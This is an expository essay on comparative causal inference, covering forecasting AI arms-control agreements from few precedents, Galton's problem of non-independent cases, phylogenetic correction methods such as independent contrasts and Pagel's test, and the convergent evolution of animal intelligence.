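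Suppose somebody wants to predict whether rival governments will agree to restrict AI. Let A mean that the rivals all fear the technology, B that inspectors can find the places where it is made, and C that private companies lead its development. If the precedents followed the pattern in the table and AI is an AbC case, the forecast depends on whether shared fear is enough when inspectors cannot find where the technology is made. Optimists who cite successful treaties and pessimists who say those treaties needed inspection are both assuming an answer, since the treaties fit either view.

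Before arguing about the empty row, people should check that AI belongs in it. If inspectors can find the large data centers where companies train AI systems, then AI is an ABC case and has a precedent. But anyone can put AI back in an empty row by adding another condition, such as that copies cost almost nothing. Every case is unprecedented if the list of conditions is long enough, so AI's uniqueness is a reason to doubt a forecast only if the features that make it unique affect the outcome.

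Theory can sometimes fill the missing row. *Mill's Methods of Induction* notes that, in principle, all of Mill's methods can use a case worked out from known causal laws, as the method of residues does. Here the analyst would need an account of what inspection does that is well tested on cases outside the table, because the four precedents cannot separate B's contribution from A's. If governments in many fields, such as fishing and trade, had refused agreements whenever they could not check compliance, the analyst would have a reason to expect no agreement on AI.

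Forecasting would be easiest if the target had everything a positive precedent had, plus something else that helps. Forecasts about AI are seldom this easy, because AI usually lacks something the precedents had. Glaesser also warns that a condition may help in one combination but not in another. Private companies, for example, might lobby against a treaty that limited their products but support one that kept out new competitors.

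Experiments can also fill a row. Ragin and Sonnett note that researchers can create the missing combinations in a laboratory, but only for a narrow range of questions. Some questions about AI are within that range. If the outcome is a behavior of AI systems, researchers can train one system with a feature and another without it, and compare their behavior. The result applies to a larger system only if size does not change the feature's effect, and testing that may require another experiment.

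Nobody can run such an experiment on rival governments, but researchers can test single steps in the argument. For example, one team could try to hide a large training run while another team tries to find it. This would help establish whether AI has condition B. If AI lacks that condition, the experiment would not show whether governments would sign an agreement they could not check.

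## Galton's problem: cases that influenced one another

More precedents would fill more rows of a truth table, but a precedent that copied another does not add a full new test. The English anthropologist Edward Tylor ran into this difficulty with a much larger set of cases in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889). He tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to see which ones occurred together, hoping to discover "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

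Tylor compared how often two customs occurred together with how often they would do so by chance. About 30 peoples named parents after their child, as in "father of Mary". In 53 peoples, or 15% of the total, husbands ceremonially avoided their wives' relatives. By chance, four or five peoples would have had both customs. Tylor put the figure at four and found 14. He also found 22 peoples who named parents after a child and whose husbands lived among their wives' families, when chance would have produced 11.

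If the 30 peoples were independent, chance would produce 14 or more matches less than once in 20,000 tries. But the statistician Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the paper, asked how independent the peoples were. Some might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Suppose the 30 peoples were ten groups of three, and each group had inherited its customs from one ancestor. Tylor would then have had about five matches in ten independent cases, which chance would produce about once in 100 tries.

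*Galton's problem* is that cases that share a source or influenced one another do not count as independent evidence.

### How cases come to resemble each other

Cases can be linked by shared descent. Tonga and Tuvalu lie more than 1,500 kilometers apart, but they have similar languages and customs because both inherited them from the same Polynesian population. European settlers likewise carried their institutions to the Americas. If two features happened to occur together in the parent society, they may occur together in every descendant, even if the two are unrelated.

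Customs also spread between neighbors. Two customs that spread from the same center will end up in the same places whether or not they are connected. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* notes that unrelated traits are likely to correlate more strongly if they spread geographically than if they change at random. In *Parasites and politics*, Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) mention the correlation between chocolate consumption, Nobel prizes and IKEA stores, all of which are common in northern Europe. Neighbors also share a climate, so they can be alike without any contact.

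People can also learn from a distant case, as the Bolsheviks did from the French Revolution. Imitation makes cases more alike, but learning can also make them differ. Japan's reformers of 1868 knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War. If that defeat helped persuade them to reform, then Japan avoided a revolution partly because its reformers had learned from China. In that case, a researcher who compares only each country's own institutions will attribute the difference to something else.

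Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, show with a simple example that dependence between cases can create an association without a common cause. The cases are arranged in a row. One coin toss decides whether a condition rises or falls along the row, and a second toss decides the same for the outcome. The condition and the outcome are unrelated, yet every row shows a strong association between them, positive half the time and negative the other half. A longer row doesn't help, because there are still only two tosses. Several separate rows would reveal the mistake, since their associations would tend to cancel out. A historian can therefore learn more from a few countries in each of several unconnected regions than from many countries in one region.

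### How many independent cases there are

Suppose an analyst averages some feature over n cases. Each case has variance σ², and every pair of cases has the same correlation r. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent cases it would be σ²/n. The extra factor comes from the covariances between pairs, which a researcher who assumes independence leaves out. An average of m independent cases has variance σ²/m, and setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective sample size*:

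m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

| Cases | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many cases the analyst adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

This loss applies to averages and to counts of how often cases agree. Correlation can help when the analyst compares two cases with each other, because whatever they share cancels out. The variance of the difference between them, 2σ²(1 − r), shrinks as r grows. This supports Marc Bloch's preference for comparing neighboring societies. The comparison still fails if the condition and the outcome spread together from one place to another. Correlation also doesn't weaken a counterexample, no matter which case it copied.

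Some pairs of cases are more correlated than others, and nobody can estimate r reliably from four precedents. The formula is more useful for checking whether a conclusion would still hold under a plausible guess at r.

### Remedies and their limits

Naroll (1961), in *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*, tested whether social classes go with political complexity in societies along two overland routes. His sifting test measured the distances between societies of the same type and dropped repetitions that lay too close together. His cluster test compared societies that fitted the hypothesis with those that did not. If the two features had only spread from one society to another, combinations that contradicted the hypothesis should have spread as easily as those that fitted it. The combinations that fitted clustered more, which suggests that the features spread together partly because they suited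 each other. However, distance along a route does not reliably show links such as the one between Tonga and Tuvalu.

George Murdock tried to choose unrelated societies from the start. He sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures, and he and Douglas White used these groups to build the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 societies. Bromham and colleagues object that its members are still related to different degrees. The Maori, for example, have more in common with the Marquesans than either has with the Balinese. About half of the sample's variables still show dependence among societies. According to *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory*, ignoring relatedness in such samples makes researchers miss real effects as well as find false ones. In one sample of 60 societies, ordinary tests found no support for a theory about what makes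 gambling common, but a test that allowed for dependence found that social and economic inequality had an effect.

Other researchers merge countries into world regions and compare the regions. *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes that this leaves only six to ten data points. Countries in different regions can also still share a colonial past.

Researchers who use statistical corrections keep all the cases and try to measure how close they are to one another. A Mantel test checks whether pairs of places that differ more in one respect also differ more in another. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) applied it to simulated variables that were unrelated but strongly clustered in space. The test found a false relationship 25% to 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

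Researchers use models of diffusion to try to represent the influence itself, for instance by using the outcomes of a country's neighbors to help predict its own. They need a list of who could have influenced whom. They also have trouble telling imitation from shared surroundings, since both make neighbors alike, and influence can run in both directions at once. Biologists correct for shared descent with family trees of species, and anthropologists have borrowed their methods.

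### Testing the remedies on nations

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, examined the 100 most cited studies that compared countries' economic development or cultural values. Only 42% of the studies on development and 8% of those on values tried at least once to control for dependence between countries.

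They then created data for 236 nations in which two variables clustered by location or shared ancestry but had no effect on each other. A sound method should produce a false positive about 5% of the time. The table gives the false positive rates when clustering accounted for 80% of the variation in both variables.

| Control | False positives, clustering by location | False positives, clustering by ancestry |
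|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | over 50% | little improvement |
| Language family | over 50% | 32% |
| Continent | 35% | little improvement |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | little improvement |
| Model using the locations of nations | 23% | still too many |
| Model using relationships between languages | still too many | excess eliminated |

Grouping nations by continent or language family corrects too little for their relatedness, because nations within a group are still related to different degrees. Averaging within 2,000 kilometers removed the false positives caused by spatial clustering but made moderate real effects harder to detect. The last two methods are Bayesian models in which closer nations can be more alike, and each worked best on the kind of closeness it represented.

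Claessens and colleagues used these models to reanalyze 12 published correlations, and six became compatible with no relationship. The reanalysis mostly used the original studies' simplest comparisons, without their other controls, so it does not refute those studies.

Bromham and colleagues had found something similar when they tested the theory that infectious disease shapes culture. In data on 50 countries, the links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy and language diversity were weak or absent after the researchers allowed for the countries' relatedness and proximity. Parasites still correlated with religiosity and collectivism, but explained them no better than climate, biodiversity or population size.

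In *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, Wolfer and Koplenig (2024) challenged the simulations by Claessens and colleagues, which used the same table of distances to create the data and to correct for dependence. Only the Bayesian models received that table. Wolfer and Koplenig found that without this advantage, those models did no better than most other methods. The reply, *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, argued that the common controls still fail, regardless of the Bayesian models' merits, and that a model should include the process that produced the data. The second point is reasonable if researchers know the process, but with real nations they usually have to guess.

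*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against correcting by default. Its simulations show that a correction can remove bias, improve precision, change nothing, reduce precision or introduce a new bias. For example, suppose schooling spread outward from one region and raised incomes wherever it arrived. An analyst who compared only close neighbors would discard most of the evidence, because neighbors got schools at about the same time. Researchers therefore need a theory of how the cases became alike before they can choose a correction.

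### What this means for three or four precedents

These statistical models are of little use with only four cases, but copying matters even more in a set that small. In the earlier example of two positive and two negative cases, a feature that fitted all four rose from a 10% to a 30% chance of being a real cause. If the second positive case is a complete copy of the first, and the second negative case is a complete copy of the first negative one, there are only two independent tests. Fitting all four cases then raises the feature's chance of being a real cause from 10% to only 18%. The chance that at least one of ten irrelevant features fits every case rises from 48% to 94%.

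Precedents for AI often have such links. Kokotajlo's three conquerors all came from Iberia within a few decades of one another. The diplomats who drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, could study two decades of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both treaties provide for inspections, but if the later negotiators included them mainly because the earlier treaty had them, the second treaty adds little evidence that governments won't restrict a dangerous technology without inspections. The negotiating records could help settle this by showing whether any government refused to sign without them.

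A case influenced by another can still show how a cause works, particularly if people copied only the condition. Governments that copy an inspection system into a new treaty cannot copy its success, so if the new inspectors catch violators and the violators then stop, the system has worked a second time, in different circumstances. Copying may even help with Mill's objection that laws have causes of their own. When a government adopts a rule because its neighbor has one, and not because of its own situation, the case is closer to an experiment than when a government adopts the rule because it already expects to comply. If people copied the outcome itself, as when a revolt abroad inspires one at home, the second case shows mainly that such outcomes can spread.

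The sociologist John Stephens (APSA-CP Newsletter, 1998) argues that historians can separate these possibilities by tracing events. Former British colonies are more likely than others to be democracies, and many scholars thought this was because Britain had passed on its institutions. Stephens and his co-authors found evidence of this in the settler colonies of North America, Australia and New Zealand. In the West Indies, however, British officials had opposed extending the vote. Their rule helped democracy there by keeping plantation owners from controlling the state. When workers rebelled in the 1930s, the owners could not crush them as plantation owners in Central America did. The unions and parties that grew from the rebellion later led the movement for democracy. Central America differed from the West Indies in more than its rulers, so the contrast alone would be weak evidence, but the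 sequence of events within the West Indies strengthens it.

The target case can also depend on its precedents. Many people who work on AI policy have studied nuclear history, and they may imitate its treaties or try to avoid its failures. An AI agreement could then resemble a nuclear one because its drafters copied the earlier text, even if the conditions that produced the original are missing.

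## Correcting for shared ancestry when species are compared

Species rarely copy one another as governments do, but they inherit most of their traits, so biologists who compare them also face Galton's problem. Biologists have an advantage over people who compare societies, because they can often use DNA to reconstruct the branching family tree, or *phylogeny*, that links the species.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed what can happen when biologists ignore the evolutionary tree. He simulated two clades (a *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants) of 20 species each, which had separated long before, and let two unconnected traits change at random. By chance, the clades drifted apart in both traits. An ordinary regression across all 40 species found a significant relationship between the traits, although neither clade had one on its own. The relationship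 came entirely from the difference between the clades, which acted like two points, and a straight line fits any two points. The 40 species provided closer to three independent observations than to 40.

Choosing species at random does not remove the problem of shared ancestry. Suppose two species differ in both brain and body weight, and each gives rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random will probably find a significant correlation, but the sample in effect contains only two species. The one exception Felsenstein allowed is when traits adapt to the current environment almost at once, so that species keep no trace of their ancestors' values.

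### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to compare the differences between related species. The difference between two sister species arose after they split, and the difference between another pair of sisters arose on other branches of the tree. These differences, or *contrasts*, are therefore independent of one another even though the species are not.

Species that split long ago have had more time to diverge, so the contrasts need a common scale. Felsenstein assumed that traits change by Brownian motion, a random walk in which each small step is equally likely to go up or down. The variance of the total change is then proportional to the length of the branch.

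Lewis (2024), in *Independent Contrasts*, gives an example with four species. A and B are sisters, and so are C and D. Each species has a branch 1 unit long, and the branch leading to each pair is 10 units long.

| Trait | Species A | Species B | Species C | Species D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 28 | 32 | 19 | 17 |
| Y | −96 | −92 | 140 | 146 |

The ordinary correlation between X and Y is −0.97, which would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the species were independent. To correct for the tree, a biologist repeats four steps:

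1. Subtract one sister's values from the other's. For A and B, this gives 28 − 32 = −4 for X and −96 − (−92) = −4 for Y.
2. Divide by the square root of the summed branch lengths. Here that is √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so both contrasts become −2.83.
3. Replace the sisters with their ancestor, and estimate its value as (X₁/v₁ + X₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the branch lengths. The species on the shorter branch counts for more because it has had less time to change. A and B have equal branches, so their ancestor gets the plain averages, 30 and −94.
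4. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), to allow for the error in estimating its value. Here the addition is 0.5, so the branch grows from 10 to 10.5.

C and D likewise give an ancestor with values of 18 and 143 and a branch of 10.5. The last contrast is between the two ancestors, and its divisor is √21, or 4.58.

| Contrast | X | Y | Scaled X | Scaled Y | Product of scaled values |
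|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −4 | −4 | −2.83 | −2.83 | 8.0 |
| C − D | 2 | −6 | 1.41 | −4.24 | −6.0 |
| Ancestor of A and B − ancestor of C and D | 12 | −237 | 2.62 | −51.7 | −135.4 |

The biologist then fits a line through the origin to the three scaled contrasts. The choice between subtracting B from A and A from B is arbitrary, and reversing it flips the signs of both the X and Y values, so only a line through the origin stays the same whichever order is used. Its slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared X values, −133.4/16.9, or about −7.9. The correlation falls to −0.63, and a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance 37% of the time.

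The calculation requires the right tree, the right branch lengths and a trait that changes by Brownian motion. When biologists know only part of a tree, they can use pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, each with a recent common ancestor that no other pair shares. Felsenstein credited this idea to a student whose name he never learned. The pairs are independent, so a biologist can count how often the animal with more of X also has more of Y. If X and Y are unconnected, six pairs will all show the same pattern about 3% of the time. However, this method throws away at least half the data.

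### Phylogenetic least squares

Biologists now more often leave the species as they are and put the tree into the regression. Under Brownian motion, the covariance between two species is proportional to the length of the path they shared before they split. For Lewis's tree, this gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
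| D | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

A and B have a correlation of 10/11, or 0.91. By the formula for effective sample size in the previous section, each pair counts as 1.05 independent species when a biologist estimates an average, so the four species together count as about 2.1.

*Phylogenetic least squares* uses this table, V, to weight the data. If y lists the species' values of Y, and X is a table with a column of ones and a column for each predictor, the estimated coefficients are

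b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

With Brownian motion, this gives the same slope as the contrasts, −7.9. *Using the Past to Predict the Present* (Garland and Ives, 2000) calls the two approaches "functionally identical". The regression is more flexible because a biologist can replace V with a table based on another model of evolution. One common adjustment multiplies the covariances between species by a number from 0 to 1, estimated from the data. At 0 the result is an ordinary regression, and at 1 it matches the contrasts.

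An ordinary regression requires its errors to be independent, but the species themselves need not be. If relatives resemble each other in Y only because they resemble each other in X, the errors are independent and the tree is unnecessary. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, stress this point because many biologists treat the correction as a stricter, always safer version of ordinary regression.

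### Pagel's test for yes-or-no traits

The usual method for traits that a species either has or lacks is a test Mark Pagel published in 1994. Two such traits, say bright coloring and group living, can combine in four ways. A lineage moves between these combinations by gaining or losing one trait at a time, and each kind of move has a rate.

Pagel's independent model has four rates, one for gaining and one for losing each trait, so dull and bright lineages start living in groups at the same rate. The dependent model has eight, because each rate may differ according to whether the other trait is present. The biologist fits both models to the tree and checks whether the dependent model improves the fit enough to justify its four extra rates. Because its rates describe changes in each direction, the dependent model can also suggest which trait tends to come first.

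### Two traits that each arose once

In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that Pagel's test, among others, finds strong correlations where there is almost no evidence of any. Among living animals, all mammals and only mammals produce milk and have a particular set of bones in the middle ear. Both traits arose on the branch that led to mammals. Thousands of species have both traits, but they all inherited them from the same ancestors, so the evidence amounts to one coincidence. The test nevertheless gives a highly significant result.

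The same thing happens when only one of the traits has a single origin. Mammals have gained and lost external testes several times, and no other animals have them. A biologist who runs the test will find that external testes depend on the ear bones found only in mammals, though any other feature unique to mammals would fit as well.

In *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, Boyko and Beaulieu (2022) reproduced both problems on simulated trees of 100 species. The independent model never had the most statistical support. The dependent model received on average 92.5% of the support when both traits arose once, and 99.96% when one trait arose once and the other kept changing within the clade.

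Uyeda and colleagues worked out why. Let t be the length of the branch on which the traits arose and T the total length of all the branches in the tree. If a trait arises exactly once, at a random point, it falls on that branch with probability t/T. Two unconnected traits both do so with probability (t/T)². If the traits always arise together, the probability is just t/T. The likelihood ratio in favor of a connection is therefore

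(t/T) / (t/T)² = T/t

If the branch makes up 1% of the tree, the ratio is 100. If a biologist then adds enough species to double the tree's total length, the ratio rises to 200, even though the biologist hasn't observed another origin.

The calculation is sound if the biologist picked the traits without knowing where they arose. It would then be remarkable for both to have appeared on the same short branch and never again. But biologists usually know where traits arose, and they look for ones that distinguish one group from the rest. If they pick two traits from a list of what makes mammals distinctive, both are certain to have arisen on that branch, whether or not they are connected, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1. A list of ten such traits contains 45 pairs, all of which match perfectly.

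Measured traits are open to the same mistake. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two clades with unconnected traits and made both traits jump suddenly on the branch leading to one of the clades. The larger the jump, the more often independent contrasts gave a significant result. In Lewis's example, if A and B each had 108 more of X, the contrasts within the two pairs would stay the same, but a single split in the tree would move the correlation through the origin from −0.63 to −0.99, a result with a probability of about 1% under chance. Brownian motion makes such jumps very unlikely, so a biologist who assumes it will take one as strong evidence that the traits are connected.

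### Separating a cause from a single event

Uyeda and colleagues propose that biologists test each causal hypothesis against the rival hypothesis that something unusual happened once. They tried this on a study in which researchers compared 22 lizard species to find out why some have more fast-contracting muscle fibers than others. The researchers had found that the best explanation was how a species escapes predators, by running, hiding or a mixture of the two.

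Four of the 22 were horned lizards, which eat ants and squirt blood from their eyes. These four inherited their unusual muscles from a common ancestor, so anything else peculiar to horned lizards might explain the muscles equally well. Uyeda and colleagues fitted a model that divided the explanation between escape behavior and unexplained shifts that could occur on any branch of the evolutionary tree. The model attributed a moderate share to escape behavior and found one well-supported shift, on the branch leading to horned lizards. The original conclusion still held, but with less evidence than it had seemed to have. The model could separate the two explanations partly because another species in the study, *Holbrookia maculata*, also hides from predators but lacks such extreme muscles.

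They also want biologists to draw their causal assumptions as a diagram before choosing a method. In one example, large birds are less abundant, other things being equal, and migratory birds are more abundant. If growing larger makes a species more likely to migrate, the two effects nearly cancel, and an ordinary regression of abundance on size correctly shows little effect. If migrating makes a species larger instead, the only effect of size is to lower abundance. Migration then affects both size and abundance, and because relatives share it, a biologist with no data on migration needs the phylogenetic regression to remove its influence. Both diagrams can produce the same data, so biologists cannot tell from the data whether to correct for shared ancestry.

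Boyko and Beaulieu attribute the false correlations to comparing the dependent model with a poor alternative. In Pagel's independent model, a trait evolves at the same rates everywhere on the tree. If the trait changed quickly in one clade and hardly at all elsewhere, the dependent model fits better only because it allows more than one rate. They built an independent model in which rates can vary with some unobserved factor, such as being a mammal. To test it, they took simulated data in which both traits had a single origin and changed the data so that a few species had only one of the traits. The table shows how many times more support the dependent model received than each alternative. They treat a ratio above 2.7 as substantial.

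| Species with only one trait | Against the ordinary independent model | Against the model with varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside the clade | 59.5 | 2.4 |
| Two inside the clade | 78.2 | 3.2 |
| Two inside and two outside | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The better rival removes most of the false support, but it clearly wins only when there are four exceptions. A simpler version wins in all three settings, though Boyko and Beaulieu designed it for this kind of data.

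Milk and middle ear bones always occur together in the data, so nobody can estimate how fast a lineage with milk but no middle ear bones would gain the bones. This is the problem of empty rows in a truth table. When Boyko and Beaulieu removed the unobserved combinations from the models, the dependent and independent versions became identical. They concede that no statistical method can satisfactorily test a connection between two traits that each arose once. Biologists would have to look for a mechanism, for instance in how the traits develop.

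*Robust Phylogenetic Regression* (Adams and colleagues 2024) develops another recent approach, which uses estimates that extreme observations cannot dominate. In the altered version of Lewis's example, discounting the one huge contrast would leave two small ones that point in opposite directions, and no reason to think X and Y are related. Discounting a rare, large change is risky, though, because it may be the best evidence of a real effect.

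### Counting origins

Evidence that two traits are connected grows with the number of times they changed together on separate branches. When separate lineages evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked, biologists call it *convergent evolution*. Flight, for example, evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Adding bats to a study of birds therefore tells us more about how flight affects the body than adding another thousand birds. Lineages that gained one trait without the other are just as useful, as counterexamples.

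*Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence of somatic morphology in mygalomorph spiders* (2023) applied this to spiders. It first compared separate pairs of relatives to see whether body features went with behavior such as burrowing or web-building, then ran tests like Pagel's only on the features that did.

A trait's origins are harder to count than species because nobody saw them happen. Felsenstein warned that the usual way of reconstructing ancestors, which looks for the fewest changes, can count two origins as one. If two sister lineages gained a trait separately, the reconstruction shows a single gain in their common ancestor.

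Separate origins can also have a common cause. Felsenstein noted that cold weather might favor animals that are both large and dark. If ten lineages moved into cold climates and each became larger and darker, size and color would have changed together ten times without either affecting the other. Biologists can check for this with phylogenetic path analysis, which the 2018 software package *phylopath* performs. If cold causes both traits, size and color should be unrelated among lineages that live at the same temperature. If cold affects color only through size, they should still be related. But the method cannot distinguish every pair of explanations. The expected pattern is the same whether A causes B and B causes C, or B causes both A and C, so a biologist would need other evidence, such as fossils that show whether A or B came first.

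## What independent origins of intelligence show about its causes

Intelligence seems to have evolved more than once. Apes use tools, crows make them from sticks and leaves, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) defines intelligence as a set of sophisticated abilities such as solving problems, handling complex social situations and planning ahead. It argues that intelligence evolved separately in several groups, including apes, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), corvids (the crow family), parrots and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). If so, each group is a positive case, and a condition that any one of them lacks is not necessary for intelligence.

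### What each lineage rules out

Large brains use a lot of energy, so biologists look for pressures that favored them despite this. According to social theories, animals needed intelligence to cooperate and compete with members of their group. According to ecological theories, they needed it to find food or extract it from shells, husks and crevices. Long life and parental care may also be necessary, because large brains grow slowly and learning takes time. Other researchers measure the brain's size or count its neurons.

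| Proposed condition | Apes | Corvids | Parrots | Cetaceans | Octopuses | Eliminated as necessary by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting social bonds | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | octopuses |
| Food that must be extracted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | cetaceans |
| Long life | over 40 years | over 15 years | yes | over 40 years | under 2 years | octopuses |
| Parental care of young | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | octopuses |
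| Large brain in absolute terms | yes | no | no | yes | no | corvids, parrots, octopuses |
| Many neurons | yes | yes | yes | yes | up to 500 million | depends on the threshold |

Most of the entries follow Amodio and colleagues. The parrot entries generalize about a varied group. The last row has no clear answer because an octopus has far fewer neurons than a human (nearly 100 billion) but far more than a honeybee (under a million).

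Octopuses are the strongest test because they lack so many of the traits that the vertebrates share. Most live alone, die after breeding once and never care for their young after they hatch. But Amodio and colleagues think it is too early to reject social theories even for octopuses. Some live in clusters of dens, and a male that approaches a female risks being eaten, which is a kind of social problem. Octopuses therefore show that lasting bonds are not necessary for intelligence to evolve, but they do not rule out the need for some other form of social challenge.

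These eliminations also depend on octopuses being intelligent in the relevant sense. Octopuses can pull an L-shaped food container out of a crevice whichever way it is turned, and their performance did not fit simple trial and error. But an octopus may carry coconut shells only because it associates them with surviving an earlier attack. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) warns against imagining octopus minds as lesser versions of our own. If octopuses do not count as a positive case, lasting bonds, long life and parental care could still be necessary for intelligence, because every other lineage in the table has them.

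Social life may still have driven the evolution of intelligence in apes, even if it played no part in octopuses.

### A different route for cephalopods

Amodio and colleagues propose that cephalopods became intelligent for different reasons than other intelligent animals. Around 530 million years ago, the shell of their snail-like ancestors became a float, and arms and a centralized brain appeared at about the same time. Around 275 million years ago, the ancestors of octopuses lost the shell, and those of squid and cuttlefish moved it inside the body. Without an outer shell, they could live in many more places but were easier for predators to catch. Animals that are likely to be eaten soon do best to breed early, so cephalopods evolved short lives. The threat from predators, along with harder ways of finding food, also favored intelligence.

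Their comparison with other molluscs can be set out as a truth table:

| Molluscs | Centralized brain came first | Lost the outer shell | Counted as intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snails | no | no | no |
| Sea slugs | no | yes | no |
| Nautiluses | yes | no | no |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | yes | yes | yes |

Nautiluses kept their shells, and they live up to 20 years and breed several times, as the theory predicts. Several groups of sea slugs lost theirs and have short lives, but never evolved large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that sea slugs' brains were not complex enough to begin with. All four rows of the table have cases, but the only row in which large brains evolved represents a single origin, so arms with suckers would fit the table equally well as a cause.

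Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared cephalopod species with one another. They read 3,933 papers and analyzed 79 species, correcting for shared ancestry and body size. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the interval (−0.60 to 0.17) includes zero, so there may be no difference. Basava and colleagues think the seafloor offers more food to an animal that can learn how to get it, though they do not claim their correlations prove this.

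The finding about social life is weaker than a sample of 79 species would suggest. Only squid and their close relatives form schools, so the data contain few independent changes between solitary and group living. The researchers also measured only the central nervous system, which leaves out up to 60% of an octopus's neurons, mostly in the arms.

### Brain size and self-control

Absolute brain size looked like a promising explanation after MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search the new place. In the other, the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and bumped into the wall. Species with larger brains did better,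 and great apes did best. Social group size was a poor predictor.

However, 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, with ten trials for each bird. The table combines their results with some of MacLean's.

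| Species | Correct | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Gray wolf | 77% | 127.1 |

Jackdaws made fewer mistakes than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large, so a large brain is not necessary for success on this task. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) found that great tits, whose brains are 3% the size of a raven's, scored 80%. Size may still matter within a lineage, since among the ten bird species that Kabadayi and colleagues analyzed, those with larger brains did better.

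The cylinder task may not measure intelligence well, though. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could match apes but did worse when the tube was smaller. Kabadayi and colleagues noticed that four of MacLean's bird species improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were still learning about transparent objects. Parrots, like apes and corvids, will wait longer than most animals for a better reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task fails to measure their self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected that MacLean's results give no insight into how self-control evolved. Resisting a useless movement is a simpler skill than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

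### Why studies of primates disagree

Many comparative studies use brain size as the outcome, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. This may be because fruit is harder to find or because it supplies more energy, and the correlation fits both explanations.

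*Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* reports that Powell and colleagues, also in 2017, found brain size was linked to home range, diet and the time of day when a species is active, but not to group size. Their results changed when they switched datasets, even with the same species and variables. Wartel and colleagues (2019) also got different results from different brain and behavior data.

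Later studies again linked brain size to social life. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that all the best models of primate brain size included diet, but that two measures of social life were also linked to brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022). Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) and offered a partial explanation for the conflicting results. Social life tends to be associated with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex, its layered outer part, while diet tends to be associated with brain size relative to the body. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about why large brains evolved, depending on which measure they use.

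The pattern in primates does not reliably hold in other animals either. According to the review by Basava and colleagues, solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones, and the largest-brained cetaceans live in medium-sized groups. Large brains go with long lives in parrots, but one analysis found the reverse in cetaceans. These results could mean that social life and long life have different effects in different lineages, or that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence.

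### How separate bird and mammal brains are

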